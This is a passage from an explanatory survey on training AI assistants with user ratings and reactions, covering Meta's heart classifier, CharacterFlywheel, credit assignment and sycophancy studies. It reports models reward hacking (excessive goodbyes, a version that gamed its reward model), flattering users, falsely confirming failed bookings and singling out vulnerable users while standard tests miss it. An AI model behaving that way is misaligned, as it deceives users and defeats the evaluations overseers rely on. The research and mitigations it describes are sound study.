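With a scale such as "bad, fine, good", the team would also have to decide whether "fine" counts as praise, as criticism or not at all. The simplest suggested approach is to treat ratings above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, with more weight on extreme ratings.

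The classifier and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization are closely related. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple yes-or-no classifier, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization becomes a variant of logistic regression, the standard statistical method that uses the cross-entropy loss. Developers can use a classifier to score new responses and check a new model before release, while Kahneman–Tversky Optimization in its standard form learns only from the labelled responses.

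### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

In Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, Han and colleagues at Meta used the classifier approach to predict heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because of their link to users returning. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a 10-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. These figures don't show that better responses kept people coming back, because people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

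Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. A random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 hearts, and a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right about 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of one million examples, 10% of which had hearts.

The other 900,000 examples counted as negative only because users had not left a heart, though many of those responses were probably good. The classifier, called P[Love], therefore learns to predict which responses get hearts, and users can be satisfied without leaving one.

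#### What a score of 0.5 means

Because hearts were 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, the classifier's scores are far too high to read as real probabilities. The correction works on odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

true odds = odds from the score × (live odds / training odds)

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1. To correct for the difference between live use and the training data, multiply those odds by the live odds of a heart (0.001/0.999) and divide by the training odds (0.1/0.9). The result is about 0.009, so a response with a score of 0.5 has about a 0.9% chance of getting a heart.

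| Score | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

Han and colleagues don't give this correction, which assumes they sampled at random from the messages with hearts and from those without. It never changes the order of responses, so they could rank them without it, but a team would need it to forecast how many hearts a new model will get.

#### Forecasting live reactions

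Given one message that got a heart and one that didn't, P[Love] gives the first a higher score 85% of the time. Some of that success may come from recognising the type of conversation. Hearts are concentrated in areas such as companionship and personal writing, so a classifier could do fairly well without judging the response.

A more useful test is whether the scores predict how users will react to a new model. Han and colleagues had ten earlier models answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each model's average score with the change in its rate of heart reactions in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

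However, Meta hadn't trained any of those ten models to earn hearts. A model trained on P[Love] can raise its score without getting more hearts from users, so the forecast may be less reliable for these models, where the team needs it most.

#### Training for hearts

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. In training, the model repeatedly wrote four responses to a prompt and learned from the one with the best score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

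| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The average P[Love] score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, somewhat more than the hearts did. Both predictions are still within the margins of error, which are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%, respectively. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

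Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores matter. The drops in points, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. Under the model, they mean that annotators would prefer a baseline response to a moderate one about 52% of the time and to an aggressive one about 56% of the time. The aggressive version was therefore noticeably, but not drastically, less helpful.

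Users gave more hearts mainly because responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style.

The trained models learned to say goodbye more often, which was a form of reward hacking. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

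The researchers limited the problem by trying several weights to find one that was low enough. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. With a weighted sum, a model can make up for a less helpful answer by being more charming. A minimum helpfulness score would require it to be useful first, and a goodbye would earn a reward only where it made sense.

### CharacterFlywheel: user signals in a supporting role

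A second Meta project was more cautious with user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people chatted. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. The team also trained classifiers to predict five signals from users: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written comments, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes.

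The models for thumbs-up and continuing the conversation mostly agreed with the annotators' preferences. Even so, Nie and colleagues found four biases that made user signal models unsuitable as a direct reward:

- **Delayed feedback:** users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a thumbs-up model favours long answers over questions.
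- **Endings:** users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- **Topics:** the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can do well by recognising the topic.
- **Earlier turns:** the classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest response.

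The first two biases directly reward bad habits, and the second produced Meta's goodbyes. The last two come from the topic and the earlier turns, which are identical when a training system compares several responses to the same message, so they don't favour any of the responses. But a classifier that relies on the topic and earlier turns may have learned little about what makes a response good.

#### The failure of version 12

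Before releasing a new version, the team calculated its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a reward model preferred the new version's response to the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of comparisons on conversations from ordinary users. Version 12 won 70.7% on those conversations, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing.

In the live test, version 12 barely changed how regularly people chatted (+0.05%), and those who did chat engaged 2.9% less. The previous version had raised this engagement by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that people didn't like. It also used far more emojis than most other versions.

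The team now treats a very high win rate as a warning. It aims for about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. It also investigates when results on user conversations differ widely from results on internal ones.

These win rates came from models of annotators' preferences, so version 12 isn't direct evidence against thumbs ratings. It shows that even a reward model trained on more carefully controlled data becomes unreliable when training optimizes too strongly for its score. Nie and colleagues describe the data from users as noisier, which is a good reason to optimize less strongly for rewards based on it.

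#### Selecting examples

The team therefore uses only the thumbs-up and continuation models, and only to help select training examples. A model writes several responses to a real user's message, and the scoring system ranks them. If the best response scores above a threshold, the team trains the next version to imitate it. The thumbs-up and continuation models add extra scores to this ranking, but the main reinforcement learning stage doesn't use either model.

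Selecting examples leaves less room to exploit the score because the system can only choose among responses an existing model already writes. Selection alone doesn't make training safe, though. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four responses, but they repeated this with an updated model over about 10,000 training steps, and small preferences for "bye" accumulated. Nie and colleagues' approach is safer mainly because user signals play a minor role and the team checks each version before selecting the next set of examples.

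In another of their experiments, three annotators judged each of a set of response pairs. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair did about as well as those trained only on pairs where all three agreed. But single opinions worked less well for testing. Training raised one model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against single opinions, compared with 66.8% to 71.0% when measured against unanimous judgements. Noisy ratings from individual users may therefore be good enough to train a model, but a company needs more reliable judgements to find out whether the training worked.

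### Sharing one session rating among many actions

A heart or thumbs-up applies to one response, but a session rating covers everything the assistant did. In a long coding session, that may be hundreds of actions, such as reading files, running tests and editing code. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of deciding which actions deserve the praise or blame. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, puts typical agent tasks at between 10 and more than 100 turns. In one software engineering test, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

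The simplest method gives every action in a session the same score. If Claude makes 80 good edits and then deletes the wrong file, a rating of "bad" counts against all 81 actions. With enough sessions, the errors partly cancel out, because deleting the wrong file will appear more often in bad sessions than good edits will. But this takes a lot of data. Suppose a habit lowers the share of "good" sessions from 80% to 75%. By the formula for A/B tests, a company would need about 1,100 rated sessions with the habit and 1,100 without it to detect the effect. If one session in 1,000 gets a rating, collecting that many ratings would take about 2.2 million sessions.

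Even then, the company might draw the wrong conclusion. Claude may rerun tests more often when a bug is difficult, and difficult bugs also lead to bad sessions, so rerunning tests would look harmful.

#### Splitting the score

One approach learns a separate reward for each turn. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) starts from a single score that a person gives after a conversation, and trains a model to assign rewards that add up to it:

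loss = (overall score − sum of the turn rewards)²

Many ways of dividing a conversation's score among its turns fit equally well. A score of 3 for two turns could mean 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 each. The model can only learn which division is right by seeing similar turns in many conversations with different scores, so the method also uses listeners' nonverbal reactions as clues. A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), has a language model divide the score instead.

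RUDDER, an older method that the follow-up uses for comparison, predicts the final score after every step and credits each step with the change in the prediction. If the predicted chance of a "good" rating falls from 80% to 30% when Claude deletes a file, the deletion gets −0.5. The method is intuitive, but it requires a model that can predict session ratings well.

#### Using what happens during the session

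Several methods from 2026 use the user's reactions during the conversation to assign rewards. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) rewards the final result, but also assigns credit for everything the agent did between two user messages, based on how the user reacted. An agent that makes a mistake and later repairs it can be penalized for the mistake and credited for the repair. *EIBench* (2026) does something similar with simulated users, whose emotional state changes after each reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also learns from the user's next message, but assigns credit to individual tokens.

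*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) applies the idea to real coding sessions. Only 4% of the segments had data on whether the code survived, and only 6% had data on whether a project merged the changes. To learn from the rest, the researchers had a language model label every segment for 24 features, including common mistakes and signs of user frustration. They used these labels to help train a critic, a model that scores an agent's work. Session ratings could be another outcome used to train such a critic, and the 24 features would help identify what went wrong.

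#### Trying the task again

If an agent can repeat a task, researchers can test directly which decisions mattered. *TreeHCA* (2026) tries several continuations from the same point and credits each decision according to how often the continuations succeed. Other methods adjust how finely they divide the credit. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates which turns helped and which tokens mattered within each turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole task with credit for each step, in proportions that depend on the probability the model assigned to its own response.

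These methods suit tasks that a program can restart and check. In a session with a real user, a program can't check the result, and the user won't repeat the work so that the agent can try a different edit.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to solving this problem. Its agent completes each task once and gets one piece of feedback from the user. The system saves a copy of the files from before the task, and when the computer is idle, the agent retries the task several times in that copy. A model uses the original attempt and the user's feedback to write a list of criteria, scores the new attempts against it, and trains the agent on the differences. The user doesn't see these attempts.

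On a test with 4,200 office and AI research tasks, this method improved two small models more than the other methods the researchers tried. But the feedback came from simulated users, who gave a score between 0 and 1 and a written comment. The Claude Code survey provides one of three answers and no comment, so a model would have much less to base its criteria on. The method also needs a copy of the user's files, which is far more data than a session survey collects. That is reasonable for an assistant that runs on the user's own computers, the case Tan and colleagues have in mind.

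Better algorithms also can't make up for important information missing from the transcript. Zhang proves that, in such cases, the same transcripts and outcomes can be consistent with an action having helped or having done harm. For example, the transcripts may not show that users were in a hurry whenever Claude skipped the tests. To find out what skipping them did, researchers would have to restore the same situation and have Claude run the tests. They can restore files, but they can't recreate a user's impatience.

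### Which companies train on ratings

Meta has published the most detail about using reactions as a reward. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs ratings this way in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies allow training on conversations with thumbs ratings. Cursor trains on what programmers do with its suggestions and on their follow-up messages.

A company that has permission to train on rated conversations may not use the ratings as rewards. It could instead train the model to imitate responses that got a thumbs-up, or collect the ones that got a thumbs-down and write better answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't specify which of these the companies do.

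Anthropic doesn't use answers to the Claude Code session survey for training. They would probably be of little use for it, because a training system couldn't determine which actions to reward from a rating with no session attached.

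## How optimising for approval goes wrong

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, and an update to GPT-4o flattered people until OpenAI withdrew it. These could be unrelated accidents, but a general argument predicts that training on approval will keep producing failures like them:

1. People approve of what pleases them at the time, which isn't always what serves them best.
2. They can't check everything an assistant tells them or does for them.
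3. Training makes whatever wins approval more common, whether or not the approval was deserved.

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. If the assistant reports the error, the disappointed user may press thumbs-down. If it claims that the flight is booked, the user will probably press thumbs-up, because they can't see the error. A company that trains the assistant on these ratings rewards it for lying, even though nobody there intended to. Flattery can also win approval, so training on ratings can reward it too.

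The answer people like is usually also a good answer, and in those cases training on ratings improves the assistant. The harm depends on how often the two differ, and on how strongly training favours the liked answer over the good one when they do.

### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

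In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to a version that disapproved. Those who got the endorsement rated the responses about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But on seven-point scales, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

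The other two experiments used invented conflicts based on Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or admission of fault in 75% of the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict after the critical advice, and in 50% of those written after the flattering advice.

Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently mistook its flattery for impartial advice. Telling them that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the advice influenced them just as much.

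The experiments have some important gaps. They included no neutral version, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of being told off. In the live chats, nobody could establish who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised. Still, participants clearly didn't rate advice lower when it made them less willing to make up.

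#### Evidence from preference data

People who prefer flattery in conversations about personal conflicts might not prefer it in ordinary use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human preferences. A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid.

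| Collection | Who chose | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining cases, the two responses agreed with the user equally. The gaps were small, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was harmless. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply want a model to agree with them.

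People's preference for agreement seems weak on average but strong in some of the conversations where it could do the most damage. In Chatbot Arena, the collection most like product ratings, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable response when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Among the Community Alignment annotators, the gap for such claims was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable response. The Chatbot Arena gap was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones.

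### Thumbs ratings for risky Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in ratings from a real product. They searched conversations with Claude for three kinds of risk:

- The conversation could distort the user's beliefs, for example if Claude confirms that the neighbours are spying on them.
- It could distort their value judgements, for example if Claude declares their partner "toxic" and they accept the verdict.
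- It could distort their actions, for example if Claude writes a message to an ex that they send unchanged and that doesn't reflect what they want.

The researchers call this "disempowerment potential". They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe".

Anthropic reported that severe potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, occurring in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were more common, especially in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

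Sharma and colleagues also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential received positive ratings more often than the baseline. The pattern held across subjects, so it wasn't just that people discussing relationships rate more generously than programmers.

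The ratings changed when there were signs of actual harm. If a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message they later regretted, the positivity rate was well below the baseline. But if the user had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, the rate was still above the baseline. This fits the second step of the argument, since people can't mark down a response for a mistake they still believe.

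The drop in ratings after regret partly results from the method, because the classifier identified many of these cases by users' expressions of regret. Users who say "I should have listened to my intuition" are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

#### What could explain the higher ratings

The comparison covers only people who chose to rate, so non-response bias could affect it. The classifier is another source of error. It came within one severity level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

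The biggest gap is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who talks to Claude about a break-up for two hours might give a thumbs-up because it was patient, and might have done so even if it had refused to judge their ex. The study therefore can't show that the risky part of the conversation led to the rating, or that anyone came to harm. It does show that a company couldn't rely on thumbs ratings to detect problems in these conversations, because a team that looked only at ratings would conclude that the conversations were going unusually well.

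Some users may also want to hand over decisions, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge isn't always a problem. People often defer to doctors and accountants. Whether handing over a decision harms users depends on whether the advice fits the facts and their own values, and a thumbs-up doesn't measure either.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers to a question get one reward and all correcting answers get another, their result becomes

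new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the reward for agreeing with the user's false belief minus the reward for correcting it. The number β measures how strongly training optimises for the reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing half a point higher than correcting it. Training with β at 1 raises that rate to 29%, and stronger training, with β at 4, raises it to 65%. If the reward model instead scores the correction half a point higher, training with β at 4 cuts the rate to 3%.

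The same method can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answer the reward favours. Training has little effect if the model almost never agrees with a false belief, because there is hardly any agreement to amplify. This is one reason to expect fewer problems with well-known facts than with personal disputes, where a model can easily take either side.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement above correction when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and choosing from a larger number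 made it more common still. On the other questions, choosing answers this way had the opposite effect.

These reward models learned from comparisons between responses, not from thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. They didn't test this, but it's plausible. Users who give thumbs ratings are always judging answers to their own questions, so the effect would make their ratings riskier than an independent annotator's.

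### Learning to lie to simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the whole argument in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had it talk to other language models, which played users and rated its responses.

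The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, and repeated the process with the updated model. They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful that they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
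| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie, change the subject or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after choosing the harmful option | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned it.

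The booking setting is the clearest example of concealment. The user couldn't see the error message, so a false confirmation earned a good rating. Sometimes the model instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user who changed their mind would not find out that the booking had failed.

#### Targeting 2% of users

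Because not all real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, the researchers made most of the simulated users in the therapy setting give sensible ratings and only a small share reward harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from background information in the conversation. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

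This result was possible even though 98% of users were punishing the harmful behaviour, because a language model can respond differently to different users. It gets the highest total reward by giving each group of users what that group approves of. Personalisation usually works this way too, and most of the time it is welcome.

It also makes the problem harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, even when all the simulated users had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% had done so, the tests showed no change. They didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour, so a much larger test of the same kind would have missed it too.

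#### Mixed results from the safeguards

In one of two attempts to prevent the damage, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This didn't help much, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. A company that relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer than it was.

The other safeguard was a second language model that removed harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but no version of it worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, a subtler tactic that earned similar approval.

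### How far the simulation applies to real products

These results are open to objection because no real person rated anything. The researchers also chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that their setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated users only have to resemble a small minority of real ones, because the model learned to target 2% of users. They also cite Wen and colleagues, whose experiment with human evaluators found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince people that wrong answers are right.

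This is a good answer to the claim that such users don't exist. It's less clear that a model would learn to identify them in a real product, where few people rate anything. If users rate 0.6% of turns, as in Google's study of a coding tool, and 2% of the ratings come from vulnerable users, about one turn in 8,300 produces such a rating. A chatbot with 100 million turns a day would still collect 12,000 of these ratings, but only some would concern a harmful request, and they would be much noisier than ratings from simulated users.

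Real training also combines approval with many other rewards, while this experiment relied mainly on approval. The results therefore show what a model can learn from approval, but give little evidence of how often this happens in products. In the closest real cases, neither OpenAI nor Meta reported that its model had learned to single out vulnerable users.

Later studies have tested parts of the argument on newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

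Models therefore already adjust how much they agree with a user based on the information they have about that user, though the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings caused this. The profiles were also synthetic, and real assistants may have less information about their users, or messier information. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a related danger, that language models can become misaligned when they compete for an audience. None of this work repeats the full experiment by training a current model on real users' ratings and then checking whether it targets some of those users.

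### Users who manipulate ratings on purpose

Williams and colleagues give strategic rating as one reason not to trust feedback, since users can use ratings to encourage behaviour that a company doesn't want. They also warn that feedback could teach a model harmful behaviour that appears only with a certain type of user, which is hard to notice from averages.

A company can reduce the risk by limiting the weight of any one person's ratings and by checking ratings for unusual patterns before training on them. These precautions work best against a few people who submit many ratings, but they do nothing about sincere users who all give high ratings to the same bad model behaviour, which is probably the more common problem.

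### What might help

#### Giving approval less weight

The simplest remedy is to give approval a small weight in the total reward. In Meta's experiments with hearts, this limited the damage but didn't stop the model from saying goodbye.

Giving approval a low weight protects users only when another reward favours a different answer. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on helpfulness, and the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher on approval after weighting. The honest answer wins by 0.9. But if both answers score the same on helpfulness, the flattering one wins by 0.1, and training repeats that result many thousands of times. Cheerful goodbyes probably win this way, since they barely lower the other scores.

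Nie and colleagues used thumbs scores only to help select training examples. This gives approval even less influence, but the company also learns less from its users.

#### Constraints from other rewards

The reward models that companies already use may not cancel out the bad effects of optimising for approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as answers picked at random.

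This is partly reassuring, because the thumbs ratings suggested that the reward model might score disempowering answers higher, and it didn't. But it didn't score them lower either, so if a company added a thumbs reward that favoured such answers, this model probably wouldn't offset it. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

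A more direct approach is to subtract points when the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making this agreement more common. In the earlier example, where agreement scored half a point too high, a half-point penalty keeps the rate at the original 20%. Removing the remaining sycophancy would take a larger penalty.

The researchers haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers. Detecting false beliefs and agreement reliably is hard. Training with a bad detector could lead a model to argue with users who are right, or to express agreement in phrasing that the detector misses.

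Some deceptions are easier to catch because the company has a record of what happened. In the booking example, it can compare the assistant's claim with the error message and penalise any mismatch. That would catch the lie but not the remark about the weather in New York, so the company would also have to reward the assistant for reporting the error. The company has no such record for checking the answer to a question like "Was I unfair to my sister?"

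#### Separate tests

A test that doesn't depend on users' approval can catch a problem that earns high ratings. A basic sycophancy test might well have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o before release. But Williams and colleagues' results show that a general test can miss behaviour that depends on who the user is.

Better tests would therefore include realistic information about users, like the profiles Bhattacharjee and colleagues used. They would also need to distinguish warranted agreement from flattery, because otherwise a model could pass just by being disagreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader to make this distinction, and in one check it matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of the examples.

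Tests can also measure how a model affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on conversations about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour, including in decisions with real stakes. Such experiments are much more informative than an automatic grader's score, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every small update.

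Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require sycophancy audits before a model is released, because they doubt companies will fix something that keeps users coming back. The commercial incentive is real, but Anthropic says sycophancy has declined across its model generations, so companies don't always follow it.

#### Asking later

Asking users again later could correct approval they gave too quickly. The traveller with the imaginary flight would give a different rating at the airport. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted their actions also suggest that later judgements can be more accurate.

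But a delay helps only if the user finds out what went wrong. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings after they had apparently acted on those beliefs. If a chatbot persuades someone to end a friendship, they may be just as sure a month later that it was the right decision, especially if they keep discussing it with the same chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that accounts for long-term outcomes and on assistants that periodically check in with users. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues tested whether delayed ratings produce a better model. For now, delayed ratings look more promising for reducing concealed failures than for reducing flattery.

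### Whose preferences should count instead?

If a company distrusts its users' ratings and ignores them, the preferences of its annotators and staff will shape the assistant instead, and those people have their own tastes and blind spots. The company might also find it convenient to decide that users don't know what is good for them.

The evidence gives this reply some support. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, paid crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than visitors to Chatbot Arena did, so replacing users with annotators doesn't by itself remove the problem. The annotators behind Community Alignment had almost no preference for agreement overall, so the result depends heavily on whom a company asks and what it asks them to judge.

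Written grading instructions can also encourage sycophancy, even if a company collects no user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write such instructions for 20 admirable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small model with these instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the admirable values and 36.9% with their opposites. The difference is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

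Annotators have one advantage over users, which is that a model usually has no information about them as individuals. It can't learn to tell a gullible annotator from a careful one, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it may have a long conversation and a stored profile to work from.

Users know things about their own needs that no annotator can, such as whether an explanation was clear to them or whether they wanted three options or one. Overruling them on such matters would be patronising, and an assistant trained without their opinions would probably be worse. But the booking system's record is a better guide than the user's rating to whether a flight was booked. Personal advice is harder to judge because it involves both the user's needs and outside facts. A user knows better than anyone what they want from a friendship, but both the user and the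 assistant have heard only one side of the argument that ended it.
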